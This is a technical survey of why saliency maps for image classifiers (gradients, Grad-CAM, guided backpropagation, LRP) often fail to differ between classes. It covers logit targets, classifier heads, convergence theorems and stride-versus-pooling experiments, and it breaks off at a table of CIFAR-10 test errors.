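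### The part that all classes share

Let m be the average of the gradients of all classes, and let d_c = g_c − m be the part specific to class c. Suppose that m is three times as long as each d_c, and that m and all the d_c are at right angles to one another. If each d_c has length 1, the dot product of two classes' gradients is 3 · 3 = 9 and each gradient has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so their cosine is 0.9. In general, if m is r times as long as each d_c, the cosine is r²/(r² + 1), which is 0.5 for r = 1 and 0.99 for r = 10.

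The classes' own parts add up to zero, so they can't all be exactly at right angles to each other. But with 1,000 classes and own parts of equal length, the average cosine between two of them is only about −0.001.

The common part does not affect which class scores highest. A small pixel change that acts through m raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 15, 13 and 10 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 0. Simonyan and colleagues say their saliency map highlights the areas that are discriminative for the given class, a description that fits d_c better than g_c.

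### Probabilities as the starting point

The logarithm of a class's probability is log p_c = z_c − log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where z_c is the logit. Its gradient is

g_c − Σₖ pₖgₖ = d_c − Σₖ pₖdₖ.

The common part cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the probability itself is the same vector multiplied by p_c, so it gives the same map after rescaling.

Each gradient now also includes the negated gradients of the likely classes. The next table shows the effect for logits of 5, 3 and 0, with a common part three times as long as each class's own part.

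| Logits of the two classes | Cosine, logit gradients | Cosine, log-probability gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.90 | −0.44 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The top two classes share almost all of the probability, so a change that raises one class's probability lowers the other's, and the gradients of the two probabilities are nearly opposite. Their maps are therefore almost identical in absolute value. Switching from logits to probabilities can thus make signed maps more class-specific but absolute-value maps of the top two classes less so.

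A second drawback is that the gradient of the winning class's log-probability shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) gives the resulting numerical problems as the reason people usually differentiate logits.

*Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2020) proposes a compromise that keeps the predicted class from dominating every map. It replaces each class's logit with the target class's logit times a factor, then applies a softmax. The factor is 1 for the target and falls as a class's logit moves away from the target's. With logits of 5, 3 and 0 and the second class as the target, the new scores are about 2.4, 3 and 1.8, and the target's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.54. However, a constant added to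 every logit no longer cancels exactly, because the target's logit multiplies every score.

The better starting point, logits or probabilities, seems to depend on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests how well maps recover a trigger planted in the image. It recommends logits for gradient-based methods and probabilities for relatives of Grad-CAM, and the gap between the two shrinks as the number of classes grows. A map can recover the trigger without changing with the class, so this is only indirect evidence about class specificity.

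### Same predictions, different maps

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, deliberately built a network whose logits have a large common part. They started from VGG19, a trained network of convolutional and max-pooling layers with a fully connected head. For each image, they summed all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged.

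Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits changed completely, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. The logit maps for "soccer ball" marked the top-left corner instead of the ball, and those for "maze" marked the same corner. The demonstration uses only a few images, but the algebra guarantees the result. A logit map can therefore be class-general even in a network whose predictions depend on the class in the normal way.

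It doesn't show that ordinary networks have such a common part. Lerma and Lucas think one could conceivably arise unintentionally, because the training loss is the same with and without the extra term. But the usual training procedure doesn't push the last layer's weights in that direction. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the true class. Its derivative with respect to a class's logit is p − 1 for the true class and p for any other class, where p is that class's predicted probability. These derivatives add up to zero, so the changes that each step of gradient descent makes to the rows w_c do too, and the average row keeps its initial value. Momentum doesn't alter this, and weight decay only shrinks the average. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, can change the average row in other ways.

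With random initial weights and 1,000 classes, the average row w̄ starts out small, so m = Mᵀw̄ should usually be small too. The signed gradients of all classes then nearly cancel when added, so they can't all point in the same direction. If the map of such a network looks the same for every class, the gradients more likely lie along one line with opposite signs, which absolute values hide, or differ only in fine detail within the same regions. A smaller group of classes can still share a large part of their gradients. For instance, all dog breeds may have similar weights, as long as other classes balance them.

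### Contrastive targets

Subtracting logits before differentiating also removes the common part. The gradient of z_A − z_B is g_A − g_B = d_A − d_B. If the average of all other logits is subtracted from z_A instead, the gradient is d_A up to a constant factor. Neither gradient shrinks toward zero when the network is confident. But exchanging A and B only reverses the sign of the gradient of z_A − z_B, so a contrastive map has to keep the sign or show only the positive part to distinguish the two classes.

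Elisha and colleagues test how faithful contrastive maps are by blacking out the strongest 10% to 90% of pixels, in steps of 10 percentage points, and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If a map is good, removing the pixels it marks raises the rival class's probability relative to the other's.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied subtraction to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a class's logit among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. In VGG16, a slightly smaller version of VGG19, LRP marked both animals in photographs of a zebra and an elephant, whichever of the two classes it was applied to. Gu and colleagues then computed a second map for "everything except zebra", subtracted it from the zebra map and kept the positive values, which left only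 the zebra.

Their numerical test is less informative because it uses only one class per image, so a map can do well without being class-specific. They covered a 9×9 patch at the strongest point of each map and measured how far the true class's output fell. In VGG16, the drop was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 or 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation did best, with a drop of 0.448, although its maps hardly vary with the class.

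Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity of LRP maps across classes to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which send the signal to the same units for every class. They extend this explanation to the plain gradient. But as with max-pooling, the plain gradient can still have different values or opposite signs for two classes at the same units. Their LRP rule prevents opposite signs in all layers but the first, because it starts from a positive score and keeps only positive weights. They compared classes under LRP but not under the plain gradient, so their maps don't show whether the explanation holds for both.

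Walter and colleagues compare classes at each pixel instead of subtracting one map from another. They compute a map for every class in a chosen set, divide the values by a temperature of 0.1, and apply a softmax across the classes at each pixel, which gives each class's share of that pixel. They then multiply the original map by the share and keep only pixels where the share exceeds an equal split by at least 0.01. With two classes, a difference of 0.004 between the maps is enough to keep a pixel.

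The next table gives scores for ResNet-50 on a 2×2 grid test, after light blurring. Input×gradient multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blurred image to the real one.

| Method | Alone | With comparison across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Input×gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 |
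| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Walter and colleagues give the method the four classes in the picture, but not their locations. Random differences between the maps would still score about 0.25, so the rise for guided backpropagation is good evidence that its maps contain small, correctly placed class differences under a much larger shared pattern. The method most similar to the plain gradient improved much less. On ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, the average gain was only 0.04.

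Faithfulness barely changed. In a test that restores a blurred image's pixels from most to least salient, the score for guided backpropagation in ResNet-50 rose from 0.63 to 0.65, while the score for Grad-CAM in a vision transformer fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a later version of the paper, covers 18 methods and 7 architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two. It names logit targets as a main cause of unspecific maps. However, the comparison removes everything the maps share, including similarities that come from the layers below the head or from the propagation rule, so the improvements can't establish that the logit was the cause.

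### Grad-CAM and global average pooling

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define the method's coarse map in two steps. For feature map Aᵏ with Z positions, the weight for class c is the average gradient,

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z_c/∂Aᵢⱼᵏ,

and the saliency map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜAᵏ).

Many networks, including ResNet, use global average pooling, which reduces each of the last feature maps to its mean before a linear layer computes the logits:

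z_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖᶜ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼᵏ.

The derivative with respect to Aᵢⱼᵏ is wₖᶜ/Z at every position, so αₖᶜ is also wₖᶜ/Z. Only the channel weights differ between classes. All the spatial detail in the saliency map comes from the feature maps, which are the same for every class.

ResNet has a total stride of 32, so each cell of its 7×7 grid corresponds to a 32×32 block of pixels. In VGG, the last convolutional layer comes before the final pooling layer, so its grid is 14×14. Changing ResNet's last stride from 2 to 1 would also give a 14×14 grid, but the classes would still differ only in their channel weights.

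A grid with two cells, one on a dog and one on a cat, shows how these weights produce a difference between regions. Suppose one channel responds to the dog, with values (4, 0), and another to the cat, with values (0, 4). The table omits the constant 1/Z.

| Channel weights for "dog" | Channel weights for "cat" | "Dog" map | "Cat" map | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 |
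| (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3) | (12, 6) | (6, 12) | 0.8 |

The second row adds 2 to every weight. Both logits rise by 8, so the probabilities stay the same, but a third of each map now falls on the wrong animal. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the final ReLU by arguing that negative values probably mark other classes. That holds in the first row, but in the second the values on the wrong animal have become positive, so the ReLU no longer removes them.

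If the plain gradient continues back towards the pixels, it starts to depend on position at the next ReLU, which passes each channel's weight only where that channel is active. In the first row of the table, this makes the "dog" gradient 1 on the dog and −0.5 on the cat. Grad-CAM removes the negative value, but a map of the gradient's absolute value shows the cat at half the strength of the dog.

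This kind of head has no ReLU between the logits and the last feature maps, so the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give identical Grad-CAM maps at that layer. In early experiments on heads with ReLUs, Selvaraju and colleagues found that DeconvNet's signal gave Grad-CAM maps that did not separate the classes, and that guided backpropagation separated them much less well than the true gradient. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can evidently lose class information in the head, before the signal reaches a strided convolution.

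Class specificity also depends on the layer where the map is read out. In ResNets, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much less class-specific at lower layers, particularly when moving past shortcuts that connect layers of different sizes. ResNets usually change both the stride and the number of channels at these shortcuts, so the observation doesn't isolate the effect of stride.

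### Fully connected heads

A fully connected head has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so its gradient can vary across the image in a different way for each class. Grad-CAM discards this variation by averaging each channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel's gradient at two positions is (1, 3) for class A and (3, 1) for class B. The two gradients have a cosine of 0.6, but both average to 2, so the channel has the same weight in both Grad-CAM maps.

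VGG's head also has hidden layers with ReLUs, so the class signal passes through more shared steps before it reaches the first feature map. Gu and colleagues found nearly identical LRP maps for eight units of VGG16's first fully connected layer, which suggests that there was little difference between units for LRP to show even below the class scores.

To compare heads directly, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, kept the convolutional layers the same by freezing trained networks and putting new heads of one, two or three layers on top. Three-layer heads with ordinary units were more accurate than linear ones, but their grid-test scores on ImageNet often fell. The scores mostly rose when the extra layers were B-cos layers, which reward weights that align with their input, so depth alone doesn't determine whether a head blurs the classes. With integrated gradients, a three-layer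 B-cos head raised the score from 70% to 89% for a ResNet-50 pre-trained with DINO, a method that needs no class labels.

### Training the head

Gairola and colleagues also trained linear heads with two different losses on the same frozen layers. One was softmax cross-entropy. The other, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns each logit into its own probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Strides, pooling and all other layers below the head were identical, so any change in the maps had to come from the head. These are the grid-test scores for a ResNet-50 whose frozen layers had been trained with class labels:

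| Method | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 9% | 32% |
| Input×gradient | 10% | 18% |
| Integrated gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |

Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.5% and 75.6%. For networks pre-trained without class labels, the LRP score rose from 52% to 92% with DINO pre-training and from 50% to 80% with MoCo v2. Input×gradient and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently in these networks. Gairola and colleagues attribute the inconsistent input×gradient results to noisy gradients. The evidence is therefore strongest for LRP and weaker for the methods closest to the plain gradient.

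They suspect that the gap arises because the softmax output doesn't change when every class score shifts by the same amount. To test whether such a shift can matter, they added the same vector to every class's weights. Predictions and loss stayed the same, but the LRP score fell from 65.7% to 11.9%. As with VGG19, this shows only that the effect is possible, and plain gradient descent would not by itself build up such a vector in a linear head.

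Binary cross-entropy may also raise the grid-test score by changing the sign of some class weights. Under the softmax, "dog" can have a small positive weight for a cat feature as long as "cat" has a larger one. Binary cross-entropy penalises that weight because it raises the "dog" logit on pictures of cats. The loss therefore favours a negative weight, which removes the cat from the positive part of the "dog" map. The grid test counts only positive values, so a small change that turns positive values negative can raise the score a lot while barely changing the cosine between the two signed maps.

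Whatever the mechanism, differences this large complicate comparisons between trained networks. If one network has strided convolutions and the other has pooling, but they also have different heads or training losses, the head alone could explain a large gap in their grid-test scores.

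## Theorems on when the backward pass loses the class

The layers below the classifier head can also erase the difference between two classes. Under the plain gradient, this depends on the weights, as the examples with one strided or pooled layer showed. Under guided backpropagation and common forms of LRP, the loss occurs far more generally. There are three theories of why, all based on the removal of negative values from either the backward signal or the weights that carry it.

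### A random network that copies its input

Nie and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. All weights are independent Gaussian random variables with mean zero and standard deviation c. The convolutional layer has N filters with p weights each.

They treat the image x as a list of values and write its j-th patch as yⱼ = Dⱼx. The matrix Dⱼ skips the first (j − 1)b values and picks out the next p. Here b is the stride, and this is the only place where it enters the theory. The logit of a class is

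f(x) = Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢᵀyⱼ),

where wᵢ is the i-th filter and only the weights vᵢⱼ depend on the class. On the way back, each patch receives a weighted sum of filters, and the transpose of Dⱼ puts that sum back in its place:

map = Σⱼ Dⱼᵀ Σᵢ h(vᵢⱼ) · w̃ᵢⱼ.

The three ReLU rules differ only in h and w̃ᵢⱼ. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set h(v) to zero for negative v, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation set w̃ᵢⱼ to zero for inactive filters. Otherwise h(v) = v and w̃ᵢⱼ = wᵢ.

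With many filters, the inner sum is close to N times its average. Because the class weights and the filters are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. A filter is active when its dot product with the patch is positive, so the active filters' components along the patch add up. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel on average, which leaves a multiple of the patch.

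| Rule | Average class weight | Average filter | Map with many filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | c/√(2π) times the patch's direction | Noise |
| DeconvNet | c/√(2π) | 0 | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) times the patch's direction | Approximate copy of the image |

In an untrained network, the positive parts of the class weights have the same average for every class, so guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for each one. The map resembles the input image even without training.

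In the table, "noise" describes a single map. Between the maps for two classes, the same assumptions give an expected cosine of 0 under the plain gradient, because the class weights are independent and average to zero. Under DeconvNet, only positive class weights remain, so both maps contain part of the same sum of filters and their cosine is about 1/π, or 0.32. Both rules therefore look class-specific at the pixel level in this network, but the differences between maps are random and don't mark any region.

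### Filter size and stride in the copy

The accuracy of the copy depends on how well the average filter for each patch is estimated. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, keeping the error for one patch below ε takes at most about p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights per filter, ignoring slowly growing factors. For an error of 0.1, that is about 2,700 filters when each has 27 weights (3×3 on a colour image) and 14,700 when each has 147 (7×7). A fully connected unit that covers a whole 224×224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so the same formula gives about 15 million units. This is why they consider small filters a main cause of the crisp pictures, along with the removal of negative backward values.

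Those figures are for a single patch. At small strides each pixel lies in many patches, and their errors partly cancel. Carrying the same assumptions through to the whole image gives an approximate cosine between two classes' guided backpropagation maps of

(r + π)/(r + π²),

where r is the number of hidden units, meaning filters times positions, per colour value in the image. For a colour image r is about N/(3b²). The filter width drops out because a wider filter has more weights to average but also overlaps more with its neighbours. The next table applies this formula and does not report an experiment.

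| Filters | Stride 1 | Stride 2 | Stride 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Doubling the stride has the same effect as removing three-quarters of the filters. A longer stride therefore makes guided backpropagation maps less similar across classes in this model, but only because less averaging leaves more noise in each map.

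Stride also affects the copy of the image that guided backpropagation returns. The matrix Σⱼ DⱼᵀDⱼ counts how many patches cover each pixel, and the proof replaces it with the constant p, which is correct at stride 1 away from the border. When coverage is uneven, as with a filter of width 3 at stride 2, guided backpropagation returns the image multiplied by a grid. The grid is the same for every class, so the conclusion about class specificity still holds. Nie and colleagues saw grid-like textures in ResNet-50 and tentatively attributed them to the shortcut connections, but the strided layers would be enough to explain them.

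The proof also assumes that all patch vectors have the same norm. In a real photograph the norms vary, and since the average filter depends only on a patch's direction, the copy exaggerates faint patches.

### How max-pooling changes DeconvNet

DeconvNet produces noise in this network because it sends the signal through both active and inactive filters. Adding a max-pooling layer after the ReLU largely prevents this. The largest value in a pooling window is then almost always positive, which means the filter that produced it was active, so the pooling switches mostly replace the missing ReLU mask. DeconvNet's formula becomes approximately that of guided backpropagation, and DeconvNet also returns a picture of the input for every class.

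The substitution is not exact. If each of the four outputs in a window were independently active with probability one half, all four would be inactive in 1 window out of 16, and DeconvNet would still send a signal through one of them. In other windows, several filters are active but DeconvNet sends a signal through only one. Nie and colleagues conclude that DeconvNet can never copy the image perfectly, however many filters it has, and suggest that this explains the texture-like artefacts in its maps.

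With the propagation rule fixed, adding a max-pooling layer turns the saliency map from noise into a picture that is not specific to any class. Replacing that layer with a stride should bring the noise back, because a stride keeps the same position in each window whether or not the filter is active there. Average-pooling should also bring it back, because it passes the signal to every position in the window. This fits with the poor pictures that Springenberg and colleagues got from DeconvNet in their network without max-pooling.

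The plain gradient and guided backpropagation already block inactive units, so adding max-pooling barely changes their maps in this model. The theory therefore does not predict the same switch between kinds of map for the plain gradient.

### Deeper networks and trained weights

For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues show that the backward values reaching the first convolutional layer are again approximately independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the earlier averaging argument still applies. Their proof assumes that layers are wide enough that no single weight noticeably affects which units are active.

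That result is about one class at a time. Guided backpropagation also makes two classes' signals more alike as they pass backward through the network. If the signals start out unrelated, one pass through its ReLU step and a wide random layer raises their expected cosine from 0 to 0.32, three passes raise it to 0.60, and five raise it to 0.74. The cosine rises because removing the negative values gives both signals a positive average. The plain gradient keeps the signs, so the expected cosine stays at 0.

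After training, the filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate none of them. For example, first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky drops out of the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe image recovery in trained networks as partial. They have no theorem about the plain gradient with trained weights, but they expect training to favour pixels that matter for the class.

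The other change is that the weights above the first layer are no longer independent random numbers, so the map could in principle depend on the class again. To argue that it doesn't, they plot histograms of all the weights that feed two randomly chosen units in fc1, VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms are nearly identical bell curves with a small spread. From this they infer that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for every unit in fc1. A class's map is a positive combination of those maps, so it must be almost the same for every class.

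The inference from similar weight histograms to similar saliency maps is invalid, because a histogram shows which weights occur but not which input each one belongs to. The weights (1, −1, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, −1, 1) have the same histogram, but their cosine is −0.8. If all four inputs are active, guided backpropagation turns them into (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), which have no nonzero positions in common. One fc1 unit might have its positive weights on dog features and another on cat features, and the histograms would not show it. The same argument also wrongly implies that the plain gradient is class-general in VGG-16.

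Similar histograms can still help if the weights are arranged without a pattern, because the layers below would then average out the differences, as in the random network. Two histograms can't show whether trained weights are arranged this way.

The conclusion is better supported than the argument for it. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, randomising VGG-16's fully connected layers barely changed the guided backpropagation maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi had earlier found such methods only partly useful for visualising single neurons. But guided backpropagation can't merely copy the image in every trained network, since Walter and colleagues used it to recover correctly placed class differences in ResNet-50.

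### Products of non-negative matrices

The best-known LRP rule, the z⁺ rule, loses the class for a different reason. It divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores negative ones. Gu and colleagues used it in all layers but the first. For example, if a unit has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and 3, the contributions are 2 and 3, so the inputs receive 40% and 60% of the relevance. If the second weight were −3, the first input would receive all of it.

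For a given image, each layer thus multiplies the signal by a fixed matrix with no negative entries. The related methods deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use the same rule. *When Explanations Lie* proves that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, cγᵀ. All its columns are multiples of one vector c, so the result for any starting signal v is c multiplied by the number γᵀv. The class can change only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes it.

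The proof is based on the angles between the columns. Because the columns have no negative entries, no two are more than 90 degrees apart. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a weighted sum of the old ones, with no negative weights, so the widest angle can't grow. The paper shows that this angle shrinks to zero unless the matrices approach one that has a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns.

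A 2×2 example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has the matrix with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Class A starts with the signal (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). After one layer, the signals are the two columns of the matrix, and after two layers they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.55). With more layers, both approach (0.6, 0.4). The next table compares this matrix with two that have negative entries. The one with columns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) only rotates the signals, and the one with columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) stretches one direction twice as much as the other.

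| Layers | Cosine, non-negative matrix | Cosine, rotation | Cosine, stretching with mixed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

Negative entries make it possible to keep the classes apart, as the rotation does, but don't guarantee it. In the last column, the two signals also end up on a single line, pointing in opposite directions, so their absolute-value maps would be identical.

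The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so it doesn't establish how close 16 layers come to convergence. The paper therefore simulates products of random matrices with the channel counts of VGG-16, treating all filters as 1×1. Products of non-negative matrices with half their entries equal to zero converged to a single direction, to machine precision, within seven multiplications. They also converged when the matrices included sufficiently weak negative entries.

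The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation. That method removes negative values from the signal rather than from the weights, so what it removes depends on the class, and no fixed matrix describes the step. The paper refers readers to Nie and colleagues for that method.

Gu and colleagues instead attributed the loss of class specificity to shared ReLU masks and pooling switches. *When Explanations Lie* rejects that account, and the rotation example supports the rejection by showing that signals for two classes can pass through exactly the same layers and remain unrelated.

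Subtracting the map for all other classes, as Gu and colleagues propose, does not stop the convergence either. If the product had exactly rank 1, the two normalised maps would be identical and the subtraction would leave nothing. A zebra remained in their subtracted map, so convergence in VGG16 is incomplete, at least between different parts of the image.

### Filter overlap and the speed of convergence

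A 1×1 convolution mixes channels but doesn't move the signal between positions. Its matrix splits into blocks, one per position, so columns for different positions are perpendicular. This is one of the cases the theorem excludes, and *When Explanations Lie* notes that convergence then happens only locally.

Under local convergence, the backward signal at each position has the same pattern across channels for every class, but its strength can still vary with the class. With one position on a dog and one on a cat, the signal becomes a·c₁ at the dog and b·c₂ at the cat, where the patterns c₁ and c₂ are the same for all classes and the strengths a and b depend on the class. The "dog" map can therefore still be stronger on the dog. Local convergence erases class differences in fine detail but can preserve them at the level of regions.

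Fully connected layers are at the other extreme, because each unit can send its signal to every position in one step. Larger convolutional filters lie in between. Under a 3×3 filter at stride 1, the signal spreads by one position per layer in each direction, and two positions can't influence each other's direction until their spreads meet. For opposite edges of the grid, the number of layers needed is:

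| Grid | 3×3 layers before signals from opposite edges meet |
|---|---|
| 7×7 | 3 |
| 14×14 | 7 |
| 56×56 | 28 |
| 224×224 | 112 |

These counts show when global convergence can begin, not when it is complete. They also show that stride has two opposite effects. A downsampling filter no wider than its stride, like the 2×2 filters in ConvNeXt, keeps positions separate, so that step allows only local convergence. But a large total stride produces a coarse grid, on which a few ordinary 3×3 layers connect all positions. This second effect is the same whether strided convolutions or pooling layers made the grid coarse.

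In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid, and *When Explanations Lie* finds that a few overlapping 3×3 filters there cause considerable global convergence. The paper also discusses a mixed version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers and uses a converging rule in the convolutional ones. With this version, changing the class in VGG-16 can make whole areas of the map stronger or weaker, but it can't change the detail within them.

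### Whether the plain gradient also converges

*When Explanations Lie* states that the plain gradient does not converge to rank 1, because the matrices contain negative entries. But the stretching example shows that negative entries alone do not rule out convergence. More recent work proves that the gradient converges in one standard model, though very slowly.

In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) study products of random Gaussian matrices, with random masks that switch off some units at each layer, as ReLUs do. The singular values of the product measure how strongly it stretches signals along perpendicular directions. As the number of layers grows, the ratio of each singular value to the next larger one goes to zero. In the limit, a single direction dominates, so the plain gradients of any two classes point in the same or opposite directions.

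By their formula, if m units are active in each layer, the second singular value shrinks relative to the largest by a factor of about e^(−1/(2m)) per layer. With 128 units per layer and half of them active, the ratio falls by less than 1% per layer, so a tenfold reduction takes about 300 layers. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, and most of them are much wider than 128 units. The statement in *When Explanations Lie* is therefore a good approximation for random networks of ordinary depth and width, but it is not true in general.

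Shortcuts may not help at extreme depth. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) shows that products of Gaussian matrices approach rank 1 even with a shortcut at every layer, unless the network scales down the other branch as depth grows. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the statistics of a batch of images, prevents this collapse. But this result is about the forward activations of many images, and the gradients of several classes on one image may behave differently.

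Training can speed up the separation. When Haas and colleagues trained a ten-layer network with fixed masks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the singular values split into a strong and a weak cluster. This is still far from rank 1, and several strong directions are enough to keep classes apart. But the rate for random networks can't be applied to trained classifiers.

### Alignment with the input

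Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that guided backpropagation, LRP and several related methods combine the weights of active units because they filter out negative terms, and that this combination aligns with the input. This alignment would explain why the maps look clean and why randomising the network's weights changes them so little.

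The core of the idea takes one line to derive. Leaving aside constants added to the weighted sum, a unit with weights wᵢ is active when wᵢᵀx is positive. If the coefficients aᵢ are not negative, then

(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ)ᵀx = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢᵀx)

can't be negative either, and it is positive as soon as one active unit has a positive coefficient. Take the input (1, 1) and two active units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the input. Coefficients of (2, 1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B give signals with a cosine of 0.95 with the input and 0.8 with each other. If the coefficients are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), as the plain gradient allows, the cosine with the input drops to 0.32, and the cosine between the classes is −0.8.

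A positive dot product shows only weak alignment, and strong alignment needs more conditions. If K active weight vectors have equal lengths, are perpendicular to one another and each have a cosine of q with the input, then their sum has a cosine of q√K with the input. With q = 0.1, the sum of 25 such vectors has a cosine of 0.5. If all 25 pointed the same way, the cosine would stay at 0.1, and if one were much longer than the rest, it would dominate the sum. Zheng and colleagues check both the angles and the lengths of the weight vectors in VGG-16.

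Alignment with the input also doesn't always make a map class-general. When two maps each have a cosine of t with the input, the cosine between them is at least 2t² − 1. For t = 0.95, this lower bound is about 0.8, the value in the example. For t = 0.7, it is about 0, so two maps can both partly resemble the photograph and still differ a lot from each other.

Papers disagree on whether RectGrad loses the class. RectGrad passes a backward value through a unit only if the value times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) shows that with a threshold of zero, RectGrad is equivalent to guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative pixels removed at the end. The paper still claims that RectGrad is class-sensitive, based on adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network predicts another class. But an attack also changes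 the ReLU masks, so either change could alter the map. *When Explanations Lie* instead keeps the image fixed and groups RectGrad with the methods that lose the class.

### Where the theories part ways

For guided backpropagation, the theory of Nie and colleagues gives an exact copy in the random network only if all filter directions are equally likely, which Gaussian weights guarantee. The theory of Zheng and colleagues requires only active units and non-negative coefficients for alignment. Zheng and colleagues tested this difference with weights from a ring-shaped and a uniform distribution. If the ring is centred on zero, all directions remain equally likely and the original proof still holds. Uniform weights distort the copy slightly. For a filter with two weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the patch (2, 1), the average active filter is proportional to (2.75, 1), which has a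 cosine of 0.99 with the patch.

Zheng and colleagues removed weights to test their theory against that of *When Explanations Lie*. Under the theorem in *When Explanations Lie*, a product of non-negative matrices can still converge to one direction after weights are removed, but that direction need not resemble the image. In Zheng and colleagues' theory, alignment with the image depends on having enough active weights to combine. They report that their theory accurately predicts new behaviours, which is stronger support than a fit to known ones. However, a correct prediction of how closely a map resembles its input does not show how much the maps for two classes differ.

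The accounts also differ in how much depth they require. In the random network of Nie and colleagues, one wide convolutional layer is enough for guided backpropagation to lose the class, whereas rank-1 convergence builds up over several layers. A shallow network with small filters could therefore have class-general maps under guided backpropagation but region-level differences under LRP.

Fully connected layers have opposite effects under LRP and guided backpropagation. Under LRP, they make the backward pass converge fastest to a single direction. Under guided backpropagation, a single random hidden layer of 4,096 fully connected units on a 224×224 colour image has only 0.03 units per colour value, so the earlier formula gives a cosine of 0.32 between two classes, the same as for DeconvNet's noise. Replacing that layer with a 64-filter convolution at stride 1 raises the cosine to 0.78 under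 guided backpropagation but slows global convergence under LRP.

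## Experiments that switch the class or add and remove pooling

Between 2014 and 2018, three research groups ran the experiments that bear most directly on class specificity. Springenberg and colleagues removed the pooling layers from a classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the selected class while keeping the ReLU masks and pooling switches fixed. Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to a random network and measured the distance between the maps for two classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the plain gradient nearly independent of the class, but Nie and colleagues found it very sensitive to it.

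### Strides in place of max-pooling

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers need pooling at all. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and built three variants of each. The "strided" variant drops each max-pooling layer and raises the stride of the convolution before it. The "all-convolutional" variant puts a 3×3 convolution with stride 2 where each pooling layer was. Because this adds weights, a control variant keeps the pooling layers and adds an extra convolution before each of them. These are the test errors without data augmentation:

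| Network | Original, with pooling | Strided | All-convolutional | Control, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.47% | 13.46% | 10.30% | 10.21% |
| B | 10.20% | 10.98% | 9.10% | 9.33% |
| C | 9.74% | 10.19% | 9.08% | 9.31% |

The all-convolutional and control variants have the same number of weights, and their errors differ by at most 0.23 percentage points. Strided convolutions can therefore replace pooling with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on small images.

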